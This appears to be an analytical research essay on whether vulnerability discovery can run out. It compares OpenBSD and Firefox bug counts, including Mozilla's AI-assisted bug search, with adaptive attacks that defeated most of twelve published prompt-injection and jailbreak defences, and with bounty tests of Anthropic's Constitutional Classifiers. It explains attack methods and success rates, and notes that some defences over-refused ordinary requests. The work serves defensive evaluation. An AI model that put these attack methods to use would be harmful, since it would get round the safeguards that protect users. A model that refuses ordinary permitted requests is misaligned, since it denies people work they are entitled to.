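Ozment and Schechter could not adjust for effort or skill because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how good they were. The decline could therefore be due to attacker exhaustion.

The flaws in newer code offer a partial check. If people had simply lost interest in OpenBSD, reports of these should have fallen too. I compared the first seven and the last seven release periods, using the study's counts by version:

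| Release periods | Foundational flaws | Flaws in newer code |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 to 2.9 | 55 | 18 |
| 3.1 to 3.7 | 29 | 31 |

Discoveries in newer code rose while those in the old code fell, so a general loss of interest probably doesn't explain the decline. Depletion could explain it, but researchers may also have turned to the newer code because nobody had examined it yet. There was also more new code to search by the later period.

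Attackers' knowledge of a program can also change the rate of discovery. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, studied 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. For each release, they compared the time until the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time between the first and the second. The first interval was longer in 62% of releases, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. At a constant rate of discovery, the first would be longer about half the time, and with a shrinking supply of flaws it would usually be shorter.

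Clark and colleagues call this early quiet period a "honeymoon" and attribute it mainly to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new release. Releases that reused old code had shorter honeymoons, even though that code had already survived years of use. A quiet first few weeks after a model update could also be due to attackers' unfamiliarity with the new version.

Reports in 2026 described a 27-year-old flaw that an AI-assisted search had found in OpenBSD. If that age is right, the flaw entered the code in 1998 or 1999 and was there for all or nearly all of the study, but the people looking for flaws missed it. This is consistent with Ozment and Schechter's model, which estimated that about a third of the foundational flaws were still unfound. But their curve describes how quickly people found flaws with the methods of 1998 to 2005, so it could not have predicted what a different kind of search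 would find.

### Firefox: a flat curve, then 423 fixes in a month

Firefox is a much larger example. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) charts the number of security bugs fixed each month, and Willison (2026) gives the figures in a post of the same title. Throughout 2025, developers fixed between 17 and 31 a month. They fixed 136 in the first half of the year and 122 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

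| Month | Security bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 21.5 |
| January 2026 | 25 |
| February 2026 | 61 |
| March 2026 | 76 |
| April 2026 | 423 |

Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, when they fixed 258. A sudden increase in programming mistakes can't explain most of this rise. The sample of bugs that Mozilla published includes one that was 15 years old, one that was 20 years old, and one in code that people inside and outside the company had already fuzzed extensively. The earlier steady rate of about 20 a month reflected how fast the existing people and tools could find bugs, not how many were left.

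Mozilla's earlier attempts to audit code with language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), a later scan of Firefox with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148.

Mozilla next built its own search system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure. It works roughly as follows:

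1. Many copies of a model run in parallel, and each looks for bugs in one assigned file.
2. The model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, which lets the system dismiss suspicions that it can't reproduce.
3. Mozilla checks the results against known bugs to remove duplicates.
4. Engineers assess the remaining bugs, fix them and ship the fixes.

When Mozilla got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, it could put the new model straight into this system. Mozilla credits the jump to both better models and its improved methods for using them, so the figures don't show how much the model alone contributed.

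The 423 bugs came from several sources. Mozilla gives exact numbers for two of the sources and says the other 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

| How the bug was found | Bugs fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same system with other models | about 37 |
| Other internal methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
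| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system found about 345 of the 423. But the last two rows add up to about 78, more than three times the 2025 monthly average for all sources. Outside reports had risen sharply in the preceding months, and some of those researchers were probably using AI too. More than 100 people also contributed code to the fixes. Effort, skill and tools all increased at once, so their effects are as hard to separate here as in the OpenBSD data.

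The chart also counts fixes by the month they shipped, so the April spike partly reflects Mozilla releasing a large batch together. The discoveries were presumably more spread out.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs in the main batch high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It usually rates a bug high because of certain memory errors, without checking whether anyone could build a working attack. Firefox also runs websites inside a sandbox, a restricted process that limits the damage a bug can do, so a real attacker generally has to combine several bugs. The 423 bugs are therefore not 423 ways to take over someone's computer. This limits any comparison with jailbreak counts, because a successful jailbreak has by definition already got past the safeguards.

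### What happened after April

The later figures don't clearly show whether the monthly count then fell back as the supply ran down, mainly because they count different things.

Public lists of vulnerabilities usually count CVEs, the standard identifiers for publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, but one CVE can cover many bugs. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 internally found bugs under three CVEs, covering 154, 107 and 55 bugs.

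This makes the summer figures hard to use. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists 42 vulnerabilities for the release of 16 June. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (2026), from 21 July, lists 63 entries, but three of them cover groups of bugs of unstated size, so the number of bugs could be a little over 63 or several hundred.

By October, Mozilla had stopped grouping these bugs and was giving each internally found memory-safety bug its own entry (*Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158*, 2026). This change alone would raise the published totals, even if developers were fixing the same number of bugs as before. Firefox had also moved to a faster release cycle in September, so each release now covers less time. Braun and Kerschbaumer caution in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (2026) that CVE counts alone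 are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they find themselves.

The autumn figures are closer to a count of bugs. Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) reports 76 vulnerabilities in late September, around the time of the change. Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026) reports 167 for the release of 27 October, 108 of them high severity. OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026) reports 110 for the release of 24 November.

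According to Mozilla's list of advisories, each of the last two releases came two weeks after the previous main one. That works out to about 84 fixes a week in late October and 55 a week in late November, excluding the small updates in between. The rate was about 99 a week in April and averaged 5 a week in 2025. Even allowing for the different ways of counting, developers were still fixing security bugs at roughly ten times the 2025 rate seven months after the spike.

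Two releases are too few to tell whether the fall from 167 to 110 is the start of a decline, and neither total comes with a measure of search effort. The totals also mix old flaws with ones that developers had introduced since April. Ozment and Schechter avoided this problem by tracking only foundational flaws. The group of searchers was also still changing, as an OpenAI researcher reported at least six of the flaws fixed in Firefox 158.

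### Mozilla's claim that the defects are finite

Mozilla was very optimistic when it announced the 271 fixes, writing that "the defects are finite" and that defenders were entering a world in which they could find them all. If this is right, a patching cycle for software could end.

The argument starts from the advantage attackers have had. They need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Automated tools miss many flaws that a skilled person can find by reasoning through the code, and an attacker can afford to pay such a person to search for months. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview could find flaws of every category and complexity that humans can find. If machines can find these flaws cheaply, defenders can remove them before attackers find them, and attackers gain much less from a long search.

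This alone would not rule out later models finding stranger flaws that no human could find. Mozilla thinks this is unlikely. It had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it points out that people design software like Firefox in modules so that they can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how complex the browser gets.

A fixed version of Firefox surely has a finite number of defects, because it has a finite amount of code. There is less evidence for the claim that people can find them all. Mozilla compared the model with the kinds of flaw that humans already know how to find, so the comparison would have missed any kind that neither humans nor Mythos Preview could recognise. Two weeks later, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all the latent bugs, and the autumn counts suggest that this was still true in November. Firefox also keeps changing,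 so developers would have to find new flaws at least as fast as they add them.

Mozilla cautions in a footnote that as AI writes more of the code, programs may grow beyond what humans can understand, and bugs could become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve. It therefore considers it essential to keep code comprehensible, especially in browsers and operating systems.

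Some failed attacks may be the most encouraging evidence in Mozilla's account. Outside researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the objects from which other JavaScript objects inherit. Mozilla responded by freezing prototypes by default instead of fixing each escape separately. When it later read the logs of its AI search, it found that the models had tried this attack many times and that the change had stopped them. This is better evidence than an ordinary run of failures because Mozilla knows both that the models tried the attack and why it didn't work.

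### From patching code to retraining a model

A better searcher can make a flat discovery curve rise sharply, whether the target is a model or a program. The argument that developers can eventually find and fix every vulnerability applies less well to models, because retraining a model differs from patching a program in several ways.

A code fix usually changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program as it was. At least 61% of the lines in the last version of OpenBSD that Ozment and Schechter studied had not changed in seven and a half years, so what people had learned about that code in 1998 was still largely relevant in 2005. A fix can be faulty or can affect distant parts of a program that rely on the same function, but a developer can see exactly which lines changed and start looking there.

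Retraining adjusts parameters that the model also uses for unrelated requests. Comparing the parameters before and after would show millions or billions of small differences, but the developer couldn't tell from them which answers will change and has to find out by testing. Adding a separate classifier or removing one of an agent's tools is closer to a local fix, because the model's own parameters stay the same. Retraining an existing classifier has the same problem as retraining the model, on a smaller scale.

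This spread can also be an advantage. Training a model on some attacks can protect it against others, as it did against X-Teaming in the *ReSI* experiments, whereas fixing one bug in Firefox rarely fixes an unrelated one. But training can also have bad side effects, such as making the model refuse more harmless requests. A count of patched jailbreaks could therefore understate or overstate how much a round of training has improved the model.

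A program's parts are also easier to inspect than a language model's. Mozilla could give each copy of its model one file to search and keep track of which files it had covered. A language model has no file containing its refusals about chemistry. Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside one, but they can't yet go through it part by part and confirm that each part is safe. Mozilla's argument relies on Firefox having been designed for humans to understand. Nobody designed a language model's parameters that way, so a model developer starts in the situation that Mozilla's footnote warns about.

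Firefox and language models both have to handle an effectively endless variety of inputs. In Firefox, many different web pages can trigger the same faulty lines of code, and correcting those lines protects against all of them, including pages that nobody has written yet. Jailbreaks use ordinary language, in which people can phrase the same request in countless ways. A model may have no single faulty part to correct, and after learning to refuse one phrasing it may still answer another. This also makes it hard to say what a "finite" number of jailbreaks would mean.

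Ozment and Schechter got a meaningful curve for OpenBSD by finding out when each flaw had entered the code, and this method transfers well to language models. A developer who keeps old versions of a model can run every new jailbreak on all of them. A jailbreak that also works on earlier versions probably exploits a weakness that survived previous rounds of training, while one that works only on the latest version may exploit a weakness introduced by the last update. The second inference is less certain, because the attack may just need rewording to work on an older version. The developer can then plot the two groups separately. A fall in the number of older weaknesses found, with search effort held steady, would suggest that they are running out. If the number of newer ones stays level, each round of training is creating weaknesses about as fast as before, and further rounds of the same kind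 are unlikely to end the cycle.

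## Twelve published defences retested by attackers who knew them

Firefox changed little between 2025 and April 2026, but the people searching it for flaws got better tools and found far more. Researchers have made a more controlled version of this comparison with defences for AI models. When they take published defences that block nearly every attack on a standard list and test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted with knowledge of the particular defence, most of the defences fail.

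### The precedent in image recognition

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers typically make one by computing a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year, all of which their designers claimed could withstand attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. This stopped the standard attacks, but images that fooled the classifier still existed. Athalye and colleagues found ways around the useless gradient and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

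They also listed signs that an attack is faulty, which would make its failure poor evidence for the defence. For instance, an attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so a success rate below 100% points to a problem with the attack. A red team could run a similar check by trying to jailbreak the model with its safeguards switched off. If the team fails even then, its failure against the protected model is weak evidence that the safeguards work.

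One defence whose claims survived was adversarial training as Madry and colleagues had designed it. The defended classifier still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack. The training looks for parameters θ that solve:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ an alteration within a set limit, and L the classifier's error. The inner step finds the most damaging alteration for the current parameters, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to reduce the error that alteration causes, so the model always trains on attacks against its current version. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts adversarial training among the defences that withstand adaptive tests, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, doesn't protect against other kinds of attack and makes classifiers less accurate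 on ordinary images.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test by their own designers, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they tested. The designers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many who combined their defence with adversarial training ended up with a less robust classifier than adversarial training alone would have produced, because the attack they trained against was too weak to find failures reliably. Weak attackers can cause the same problem in a train-and-patch cycle, where their attacks are used for both testing and training.

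### The twelve defences and their attackers

Carlini and Tramèr were also among the researchers who repeated the exercise for language models, with others at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argued that testing had become worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier. Designers were using fixed lists of old attacks, or generic automated attacks with small budgets. The team chose twelve defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections:

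- Three add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a protective prompt that software has optimised against known attacks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text.
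- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the incoming text. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request, and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions anyway.

For each defence, the team picked the attackers they thought most likely to succeed. One was a language model that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning) over 32 sessions of five rounds per case, and was given the methods section of the paper describing the defence. Another was a search program in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed variations on earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A gradient-based attack, used only on RPO, needed access to the model's internals. The human attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

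The team tested eight of the defences in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while attackers plant text in what it reads. In the table, the fixed attack is a single standard template, and the adaptive figure is the share of 80 scenarios in which the search program found a working attack. All rows use Gemini 2.5 Pro except the last, because MetaSecAlign is a retrained version of Llama 3.3 70B.

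| Defence | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Tasks completed when not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
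| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

In the best-known result, Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the search program succeeded in over 95% of scenarios against both defences. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the fixed attack fairly well. With Gemini, Spotlighting barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack, and the adaptive attacker needed about one extra query.

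PIGuard held up best in the table, but the agent it protected completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. Some of PIGuard's apparent robustness may therefore come from blocking too much.

The other four defences did no better. The trained attacker succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in all cases against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it redirected the model to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

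The tests of MELON give a rare measure of how much knowing the defence helps an attacker. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the search program succeeded in 76% of scenarios without being told about MELON and in 95% when given full details. Keeping the design secret would have helped a little, but most of the attacks didn't depend on knowing it.

The choice of model often mattered more than the added defence. GPT-5 Mini blocked the fixed attack every time, with or without a defence, but the search program succeeded against it in 47% to 81% of scenarios. Nasr and colleagues believe the program would have succeeded in most of the rest with a larger budget, though they didn't test this.

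### What the human competitors added

Humans and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one person succeeded in each. This compares one run of the program with up to several hundred people. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two succeeded less often than the program.

The competition also shows how much an attack success rate depends on what is counted. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of the entries submitted against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching worked. That rate makes the defence look excellent, but it failed if the test is whether anyone got through. The low rate is also weak evidence that the defence helped, because the rate was about the same without it.

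Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defences, in which the agent sets its plan before reading any untrusted text. Attacks on such an agent would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios, because planted text can't change a plan that is already set. The twelve failures are therefore not evidence that every possible defence fails, although the team argues that these designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

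### Training on yesterday's attacks

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign are the closest of the twelve to a train-and-patch cycle, since their designers generated attacks and trained models to resist them. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search program reached 96%. Nasr and colleagues attribute this to training on a set of attacks prepared in advance. In image recognition, only training that kept generating new attacks against the current model had produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used. (OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker trained alongside its targets, follows this approach.)

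*SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) later applied MetaSecAlign's method to a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. Two of MetaSecAlign's designers supervised this work, so they were testing their own earlier defence.

| Attack | Success with no defence | Success against MetaSecAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set | 99.4% | 28.9% |
| Basic adaptive attack | 99.0% | 5.5% |
| Attacker trained against this model | 97.9% | 94.0% |

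The basic adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed set. A developer who ran only that test could have truthfully reported that the defence had passed an adaptive evaluation, with the attack succeeding 5.5% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues had found the same weakness in designers' tests six years earlier.

Training on an adaptive attacker's output is also not enough if the attacker keeps finding similar attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on attacks from a reinforcement-learning attacker, which mostly followed two templates. The average success rate of fixed attacks kept out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but for one family of attacks it rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and a separate search program still succeeded in 40% of cases.

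He and colleagues then ran the attacker for five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. When they rewarded the attacker only for success, its attacks became more alike, and a held-out attack succeeded in 20% of cases against the first phase's defender and 25% against the fifth's. When they also rewarded new strategies, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. Both versions ended at similar levels, but only the second version's attacks became more useful for training over the five phases. The first version is an example of attacker exhaustion inside an automated cycle, which would not be visible from the attacker's own success rate.

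### What a low score on fixed attacks does measure

A low attack success rate on a fixed set shows that the model resists those attacks, and probably close variations on them. A fixed set is useful for catching regressions because the attacks stay the same from one version to the next. A rise in the success rate must therefore come from the model or from chance, whereas in a new round of red-teaming it could also come from changes in the attackers' effort or skill. A model that fails against old attacks is unlikely to withstand new ones.

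A good score on a fixed test is much less informative, and it can't reliably rank defences. All eight GPT-5 Mini set-ups scored 0% on the fixed attack, but their rates under adaptive attack differed by up to 34 percentage points. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two training methods on the model GPT-OSS-20B. An adaptive attacker beat the method that had done better on fixed tests 57.4% of the time, and the other method 37.0% of the time.

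Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive scores comes from the number of attempts rather than from adaptation. A fixed test usually allows one attempt per case, while an adaptive attacker may get hundreds. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) separated the two effects by giving an attacker ten attempts at each harmful behaviour and, in one version, hiding the model's replies so that the attacker learned only that each attempt had failed.

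With the strongest defence on Qwen2.5-7B, the attack success rate was 9.7% on the fixed set and 45.0% for the attacker who could read the replies. The attacker who couldn't read them still succeeded on 41 of a sample of 100 behaviours, so most of the increase came from trying again with a new prompt. A fairer fixed test would at least allow as many attempts as the attackers it is meant to represent.

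The choice of test cases can also widen the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In a retest of seven defences on a small Qwen model, He and colleagues found that the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the true difference may be smaller.

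### Do real attackers have these advantages?

A developer might object that few criminals have 800 free queries per target, a research team's computing budget and a copy of the defence's design. In some of these tests, the attackers even received the filter's confidence score after each attempt.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to learn whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. Security researchers have long assumed that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a defence can't do well just because the attacker lacked resources. Nasr and colleagues accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes an impossible amount of computation, but they say that a few days on rented chips is not enough.

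This reply is right about what counts as a robust defence, but a developer may only want to claim that a stated kind of attacker rarely succeeds. For that claim, cost and access matter. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found real barriers. Attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, so attackers had to query GPT-5 itself. Even then, their best method had an average success rate of only about 5%. It did break 30% of tasks at least once in four attempts. (That is more than four times 5%, so the two figures can't be counting quite the same thing.)

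Against most of the defences, though, attackers didn't need the large budget. The median successful search in the AgentDojo table took between 14 and 46 queries. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their attacker and target on one consumer graphics card and judged the results on a laptop. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gave attackers at most ten rounds of queries and no access to the model's parameters, although they knew how each defence worked. Their attacks still averaged about 92% success across 21 defence set-ups for web-browsing agents. The objection is therefore strongest for the most robust commercial models, and weak for a typical published defence.

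A fixed query budget also achieves more with a better attacking model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this at Google DeepMind in November. By then, attacks collected in a public human red-teaming contest worked less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. The team built 100 new scenarios and attacked each with 16 AI agents that shared notes and could see one another's best attempts.

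With 150 queries per scenario, agents running on any of three weaker Gemini models never broke Gemini 4 Argon in the main comparison. By the rule of three, a developer could have concluded that such attackers would break at most 3% of similar scenarios. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13% of scenarios with the same number of queries and 34% with the full 320. The developer's estimate would have been correct for the weaker attackers but out of date as soon as attackers could use the newer model.

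These percentages are not estimates of real-world harm. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections outside the model, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model may be less likely to resist such actions than obviously malicious ones.

### Defences that held up

Some defences did well in adaptive tests in 2026. SecOPD, the new method from Peng and colleagues, cut the trained attacker's success rate on Qwen3.6-27B from 94.0% under MetaSecAlign to 9.0%. During training, the model answers a prompt that contains an injection. The original model then reads the same prompt with the injection removed and scores each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer:

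score = log(probability from the original model, clean prompt) − log(probability from the model in training, attacked prompt)

Training makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If an answer does the user's task and then obeys the injection, the method can therefore encourage the first part and discourage the second. MetaSecAlign's method instead labels whole answers as good or bad.

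Most of the injections in SecOPD's training were simple, so the result complicates the lesson from image recognition. How a model learns from each attack may matter as much as the attack's strength.

He et al. trained models to check whether each action follows from the user's request, using attacks generated with a reward for variety. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded in less than 10% of cases, and the average success rates on two small models were 2.92% and 3.75%.

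Both results come from the defences' own designers, as did the thirteen evaluations that Tramèr and colleagues overturned. The results are promising, but outsiders need to try to break the defences.

The strongest results come from defences that don't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while ordinary code that checked each reply before sending it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a softer, text-based defence with a mathematically proved limit on which actions untrusted text can authorise. Adaptive attackers never got past the limit, but they sometimes got past the softer defence and changed the task or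 format of a reply. That test was small, with 30 scenarios and a budget of ten.

A developer can rely on such a boundary without waiting until testers find few new attacks, if the proof or code covers the harm in question. This approach works better for prompt injection than for jailbreaks, because ordinary code can check an agent's permissions but can't determine whether an answer is dangerous. To detect dangerous answers, developers still depend on trained models and classifiers, which they have to assess by how hard people have tried to break them.

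## Constitutional Classifiers: thousands of hours of human testing

Anthropic has paid people to attack successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers and published the results, so they are a good example of what we can learn from human testing. The classifiers are mainly designed to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The "constitution" is a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic turned this list into a safeguard. A language model wrote example questions and answers for each category, and software translated them, reworded them and put them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trained two classifiers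 on the results. One screened the user's prompt, and the other checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

### The prototype: two months without a universal jailbreak

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. They invited 405 people from 800 applications. Of these, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

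The participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions, and could earn up to $15,000. Another language model scored the answers, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic explained the system's design to the participants and, for most of the programme, told them which answers had passed and let them resubmit once.

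The testers spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports showed the model answering all ten questions, and nine showed it answering more than six. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which put it much closer to refusing everything than any product could be.

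One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and they did not count it against the classifiers. This is fair in a test of classifiers, but an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system.

### The public challenge: five quiet days, then four winners

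In February 2025, Anthropic put a revised system online for a week and invited the public to attack it. This time the test covered only chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent a combined total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chat interactions. They had to get the system to answer eight questions, and an automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

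Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four teams did on the sixth and seventh. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal because it needed substantial changes for some questions. The other two teams combined several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

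The success rate almost certainly rose during the week, even though Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged. If each success had been equally likely to come at any point in the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7%.

The most likely reason is that these attacks take a long time to develop. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Anthropic also added cash prizes on the third day, which may have attracted more serious effort. A developer who ended the test after five days would have recorded no winners, mainly because the best attackers hadn't finished.

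### The next-generation system

Further testing showed that attackers could get harmful material past the first-generation design because it classified prompts and answers separately, and an answer could look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the replacement, which Anthropic built in several steps.

The researchers began with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the internal numbers that Claude already produces as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block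 the exchange. The system adds about 1% to the compute Claude uses, compared with 23.7% for an improved version of the first generation.

Cunningham and colleagues had red-teamers try to get each design to answer eight target questions. They called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

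| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

In 1,700 hours of testing on the final system, no attack extracted even half the detail an unprotected model gives on all eight questions. The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype, which makes the result much more useful to a developer releasing a product.

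In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, reported a successful automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers.

### How much the table can support

The vulnerability rate falls from 1.9 to 0.5 per 100,000 attempts, but the final figure is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as weak as the first-generation design, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the two-stage system, they would find one or none almost half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent and the older rates as exact, so the real uncertainty is greater. The table gives moderate evidence that the final system is more robust than the first generation, and almost no evidence that it is more robust than the two designs in between.

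The test also changed along with the system. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers the old ones, with their scoring guides, to practise on. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks, and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six questions counts as a high-risk vulnerability, so the lower rewards could have reduced the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that people developed and reported. Better practice material would have tended to increase that number.

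Comparing the prototype test with the public challenge is even harder because Anthropic changed the classifiers, questions, feedback, prizes and participants. The challenge produced a universal jailbreak and the prototype test didn't, but this could be because the revised classifiers were weaker, the grader helped attackers, or different people took part.

### What an hour of testing is worth

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours from usage logs. They divided time into fixed blocks and counted every block in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose the block length that best fitted the hours 69 participants reported. This gave a mean estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that self-reported hours may be too high. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours is therefore cautious.

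Suppose that each of the 4,720 hours had the same independent chance of producing a universal jailbreak. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the prototype then had a 56% chance of lasting another 3,700 hours (4,720/8,420). Even if Anthropic had used the same system in the public challenge, the chance of a universal jailbreak would have been about 44%.

But some of these hours were more likely than others to produce a universal jailbreak. The average active participant in the prototype test spent about 26 hours on it, less than the fastest winner of the public challenge needed. The prototype was probably harder to break, given how much it refused, so many participants may have stopped well before they had a realistic chance. In the challenge, the four winning entries took a combined 200 hours or so, roughly 5% of the total. Most of the other 3,500 hours came from people who spent about ten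 hours each, and adding more people like them might have doubled the total without much raising the chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

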